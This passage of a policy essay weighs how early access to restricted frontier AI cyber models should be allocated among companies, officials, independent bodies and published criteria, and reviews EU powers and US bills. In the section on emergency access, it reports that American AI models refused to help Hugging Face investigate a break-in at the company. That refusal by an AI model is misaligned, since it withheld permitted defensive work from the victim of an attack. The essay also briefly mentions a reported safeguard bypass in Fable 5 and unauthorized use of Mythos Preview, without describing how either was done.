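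Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. RUSI contrasts these powers, which are set out in published law, with the American preview, whose threshold is classified.

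Before August, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would use its new powers to get access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to one of its models. ENISA's testing became public five weeks after the powers took effect, but the powers can't explain Anthropic's offer, because Anthropic made it in June, before they took effect.

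The Commission's powers concern which models enter the European market, and they give it almost no say over who gets a model first. An evaluation lets officials study a model, but it doesn't give a Spanish water company early access. Restricting sales would keep the model out of Europe, which wouldn't help a company that needs to use it.

The law may not apply to a model that its developer offers only to Americans, because that model isn't on the European market. The Commission could reply that Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which the public can use. That argument might allow the Commission to evaluate Mythos 5.1, but it wouldn't give European defenders access.

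The Commission can also bargain. A developer with large European sales might give some European utilities early access to stay on good terms with its regulator, unless a US export order forbade it. But RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. They may find it easier to work with ENISA or AISI, which don't enforce the AI Act.

### Models that nobody in Washington can switch off

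HSF Kramer advises businesses to plan for suddenly losing access to an American model. Governments are trying to reduce the risk too. In June, Regnier said the suspension further showed that Europe needed technological sovereignty, but added that measures should not discriminate against partners. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a plan for AI and cybersecurity on July 7. British defense companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, have announced they will help design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to work with middle powers such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

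At the UN in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. Such standards could make it routine for several governments to test models, but they would not by themselves put foreign defenders on an American company's early-access list.

Other countries can build on open-weight models right away. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI program uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries toward such models.

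An open-weight model is a good fallback for foreign defenders because nobody can take it away, and vendors can use it to find the flaws that attackers with the same model would find. But it can't give defenders a head start, because attackers get it on the same day. Christakis therefore calls it counterproductive to tell European defenders that they are "better off without" the American models, even if Europe should depend on them less in the long run.

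China can't choose who uses its open-weight models once they are public, and it is unclear whether Chinese officials choose who gets a model before then. Fried writes that some observers compare the new American approach to China's state oversight of technology, but warns against taking the comparison too far because the two countries' laws, institutions and aims differ.

A country that builds its own closed frontier model would have to decide who gets early access, just as it now resents Washington for doing. If the British model succeeds, the British government will have to decide whether a Belgian hospital gets it on the same day as a British one.

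## How could early access be allocated better?

As of the end of 2026, American AI companies choose most early users themselves, while officials sometimes object to names, approve them or ask for a shorter list. Companies could instead choose using published criteria, or an independent body could choose the users.

R Street doubts that any such arrangement can work well. It argues that "the little guy tends to lose" whether a company or a regulator restricts access, because far more organizations need protection than any list can include. But a developer that won't give a model to everyone at once has to choose who gets it first, and some ways of choosing protect more small organizations than others.

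### Four ways to choose

A developer that chooses alone can move fast, as Anthropic did with Glasswing's first members. Developers also know their own models best, but they know less about who is in danger. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that the government has classified intelligence and understands better than developers do what federal agencies and critical infrastructure depend on. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees add that no single company can see all the technology in phone networks, power grids and banks, so a developer may unknowingly leave part of an industry exposed. Comcast may well want early access itself, but the argument applies equally to water companies.

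The main problem is that nobody outside the company can check its choice of who gets early access. If a developer gives the last place to one hospital-software vendor because that vendor is a big customer, a rival vendor can only guess why it was turned down.

Under public criteria, the developer still chooses who gets access but has to follow published rules, ideally written by somebody else. This needn't be slow. Anthropic already publishes requirements for Defense Access and aims to decide within two days, although it wrote those requirements and can change them. But if 200 vendors meet the criteria and the developer can support only 50, it still has to rank them, which allows favoritism. It could hold a lottery among applicants with similar claims, although this would sometimes pass over a slightly better one.

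Rasser (2026) gives the most detailed design for an independent body in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks. He wants Congress to create an AI security agency, fund it directly instead of through industry fees, and give its leaders fixed, staggered terms. The agency would review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it could check a specific claim, such as Amazon's report of a bypass in Fable 5, within 72 hours.

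Rasser's agency would mainly judge how dangerous a model is, and limiting the model to selected users is one of several remedies he lists. He doesn't explain how the agency would choose between two hospital vendors. An agency like this would probably choose most fairly, but Congress would first have to create it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would build on, has roughly 30 staff. A 30-day decision would have taken longer than the GPT-5.6 preview, so the agency would need to approve users before any particular model was ready.

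Officials know the most about threats and can act within hours, as the June 12 letter showed. But they are hard to hold to account while their rules are secret. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. There is no public evidence of favoritism like this, but under the current process voters might never find out if it happened.

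| Who chooses | Speed | Knowledge of threats | Fairness | Accountability | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Days | Knows the model, sees only some threats | May favor its customers | Little | Can monitor accounts, but profits from adding users |
| Company, under public criteria | Days, once the rules exist | The same, unless officials share warnings | Better | Outsiders can compare choices with the rules | Rules can require good security |
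| Independent body | Probably weeks, after a new law | Good, if its staff have security clearances | Probably the best | Written findings, audits and courts | Can require good security, but must protect applicants' secrets |
| Officials | Hours to months | The best | Depends on who is in office | Weak while the rules are secret | Can spot compromised applicants, but agencies add users of their own |

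For the next few models, the best arrangement is probably for companies to choose who gets early access under public criteria. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a slower process would have to lead to much better choices to be worth the delay. Officials could make up for what companies don't know by objecting to particular applicants in writing within a few days. If they missed the deadline, the company could go ahead, much as BIS treats a department's silence in export licensing as no objection. An auditor could check the choices later, when there is less hurry.

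This would not fully remove the pressure on companies. A developer that fears an export order might still drop an applicant after a phone call from the White House and give some other reason.

### Criteria that applicants can read

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST write the criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA and taking public comments. Under Liu's suggested criteria, a partner would have to:

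- show that it contributes significantly to a critical infrastructure sector, and name a specific job it would do with the model;
- have good enough security to protect its access;
- offer a security benefit to critical infrastructure that matches the commercial advantage it would gain;
- log its use of the model and take responsibility for overseeing it.

The vendor whose records system runs in four hundred hospitals could easily meet the first requirement. The third requirement is the hardest to apply because nobody seems to have measured what early access is worth. That requirement could still help whoever allocates access compare a security firm that will repair widely used code with one that mainly wants to advertise its access.

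Liu warns against repeating the experience of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 to work with companies and other partners. The collaborative never published clear criteria for membership, and its first members were largely big cloud and security vendors. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to be more open about how organizations could join. Five of those first members (Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks) were also among Glasswing's eleven named partners. They may be the right companies to start with, but without criteria it's hard to tell whether they were chosen for that reason or out of habit.

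Writing the criteria would be cheap. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it would cost $2.5 million once, plus less than $1 million a year to monitor and revise them. Its other main proposal, to have federally funded research centers test models against the classified benchmark, would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. Public comments take time, however, so NIST would have to write rules for models in general rather than new rules for each model.

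### Reasons, conflicts of interest and appeals

Applicants who are denied early access need to know why. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that every government review of a model end in one of five results, ranging from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to explain each result in writing and could leave out only narrowly defined national security details.

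Requiring developers to give written reasons for rejections would help applicants for early access. Suppose a developer rejects a hospital vendor because its engineers share one account. If the vendor knows this, it can fix the problem in a day and apply again. An auditor could also compare the reasons given to different applicants.

A strict ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every partner that does business with the developer. For Anthropic, that would rule out Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose software is too widely used to leave them out. The Federation of American Scientists has a more practical rule, under which a commercial relationship doesn't disqualify a partner but can't be the reason for choosing it. The developer could show that it followed this rule by writing down why it would choose Microsoft, for example, even if Microsoft bought nothing from it.

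The rules for individual decision-makers can be stricter. Rasser would give the agency he proposes conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods, which typically make officials wait before taking a job in the industry they oversaw. An official who owns shares in one hospital vendor should not help decide whether its rival gets access.

De Mooy also wants developers to be able to appeal to a different government authority from the one that restricted their model. Rejected applicants could have the same right, as long as appeals took only days. The developer should also hold back a few places for applicants who win their appeals, in case the list is already full.

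Some defenders can't wait even that long. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues for emergency access during major incidents. After American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a July break-in at the company, it used a Chinese model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of the usual days. Ondrejka is an executive at Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules. But his example shows a gap, since no list drawn up in advance can include every company that will be attacked. An intruder could pretend to be a victim to get access, so it would be safer to verify organizations beforehand and switch on their access when an emergency starts.

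### End dates and late disclosure

A temporary list with no end date can become permanent simply because nobody ends it. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to new models, but decisions to block or release a model would have time limits and be reversible. Under De Mooy's proposal, a developer could release its model when the government's review period ran out. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name a law that allows them to.

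This would have suited GPT-5.6 Terra, which was about as capable as a model already on sale. It would not suit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself restricts, because a missed deadline would not make them safe to give to criminals. For capabilities like these, the developer could instead have to either admit more defenders when the end date arrives or explain publicly why it won't.

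A head start can also be too short. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), the 90-day window in the draft executive order would have covered infrastructure defenders as well as trusted federal agencies. President Trump was due to sign that version on May 21 but withdrew it hours beforehand. A new rule could guarantee defenders a minimum period of early access, for example 30 days, unless a comparable model came out sooner.

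Delaying publication of the list of recipients would reduce the risk that hackers use it to pick targets. A developer could show Congress or an inspector general the full list immediately and publish most names 90 days after the model's general release. Whoever reviews the full list would also need to see who was turned down, since they can't detect favoritism from the recipients alone.

Statistics could come out sooner. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials stopped reporting, an inspector general or Congress would be notified, and the framework could eventually lapse. Ondrejka suggests measuring how long an authorized American defender waits for the best available tool, which he says nobody does. That figure would be especially useful if it covered small organizations separately, since a short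 average wait could hide long waits at rural hospitals.

### Should a community bank get a place of its own?

Governments could reserve places for small operators and open-source maintainers, for example ten out of every fifty. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) suggests choosing defenders by reach, which favors cloud and security providers with many customers, or by consequence, which favors operators such as water and power companies.

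A simple score with invented figures shows why reach and staffing matter so much. An applicant's score is the number of systems it reaches times its chance of fixing them, minus 1,000 times its chance of leaking access. This assumes that a leak does as much harm as leaving 1,000 systems unrepaired.

| Applicant | Systems reached | Chance of fixing | Leak chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud vendor | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5% | 55 |
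| Open-source maintainer | 80 | 0.3 | 1% | 14 |
| The same maintainer, with paid help | 80 | 0.7 | 1% | 46 |
| Community bank | 1 | 0.5 | 1% | −9.5 |

The maintainer reaches nearly as many systems as the cloud vendor but has less time to repair them. Paid help adds 32 points, more than twice what access alone adds. A program that reserves places for maintainers should therefore also set aside money for this help.

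The bank's score is negative because it protects only itself, while a leak would endanger everyone. Hiring better programmers wouldn't solve this, since even a bank that was certain to fix its system would score −9. If 100 banks like the original, at −9.5 each, got accounts, their scores would add up to −950. That sum exaggerates the harm, because a second leak would add little to the first, but the corrected total would still be far below zero. If one cloud vendor ran all 100 banks' systems, it could protect them with a single account and would score 55.

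A place reserved for small banks may do more good if it goes to a provider that serves them. The program would have to require the provider to extend the protection to those banks at a price they can afford. That could be difficult, because running Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much as running smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. Ee and Kraprayoon propose public funding for teams of engineers to work inside organizations such as hospitals and utilities. They also cite a federal program that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

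The score treats all systems alike, but a flaw in a water plant can do more damage than one in a shop's website. A water plant operator with the same figures as the bank deserves early access if its system is given more than 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider recovery time, because a well-protected power grid may recover within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

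Overlap between recipients also matters, because a second vendor that scans the same code as the first may protect almost nobody new. Giving access to a bank that wrote its own payment software may add more protection, since no shared provider is likely to check that code.

The harm from a leak also changes over time. It is high when attackers have no comparable model and low if an equally good open-weight model is due next week. The bank's score turns positive once a leak would do less harm than leaving 50 systems unrepaired. This is a good reason to start with a short list of recipients and lengthen it as rival models catch up.

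Finally, the score ignores the advantage early access gives a vendor over its competitors. Its inputs are also unreliable, because applicants will exaggerate how quickly they can fix things and nobody has reliable figures for the chance of a leak. Whoever allocates access could use the score to sort applicants into rough groups, but a difference of a few points would be meaningless.

### What the bills in Congress would change

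Congress could make some of these safeguards mandatory. In *Kicking the Tires* (Lawfare, 2026), Ball and Frazier argued that the administration has no authority to require vetting of frontier models, though it could run a voluntary system with the tools CAISI and CISA already have. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They mainly address whether a developer may release a model, and would affect who gets it first only indirectly.

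Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary who would register developers, receive safety incident reports and license independent verifiers. None of these duties would give a hospital vendor a right to early access. The July version requires reporting of unauthorized access to model weights, but the forum group that used Mythos Preview in April reportedly didn't copy its weights, so a similar leak from an early-access program might not have to be reported. Trahan has since revised the bill, which Transformer reports would set no binding federal safety standards.

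Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The effect on early users would depend largely on whether giving a model to fifty partners counts as a release. If it did, the hospital vendor would have to wait for approval too. Otherwise, a developer could serve its partners while the public waited, which would make a place on the partner list more valuable. In September, Schiff supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). These monitors might notice a developer favoring its friends, but only if the law gave them the partner lists and required them to check.

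The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Their access would be for testing, so it wouldn't help a hospital repair its software. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A developer might respond by preferring large partners with strong security, which would make it harder for a small vendor to get early access. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits might lengthen the defenders' head start by slowing American rivals, but a US law would constrain Chinese developers less. Most of the measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

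Five Democratic senators, including Schiff, have asked the administration more directly about customers. In a letter announced on August 4 (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026), they pressed it to explain its standards for judging a model's national security risk. They gave it 30 days to describe the public process behind any restrictions, including limits on "customer access" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

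Congress could pass a short law telling NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, and requiring whoever chooses them to give reasons and report the results. It could do this without first settling whether the government may block a model.
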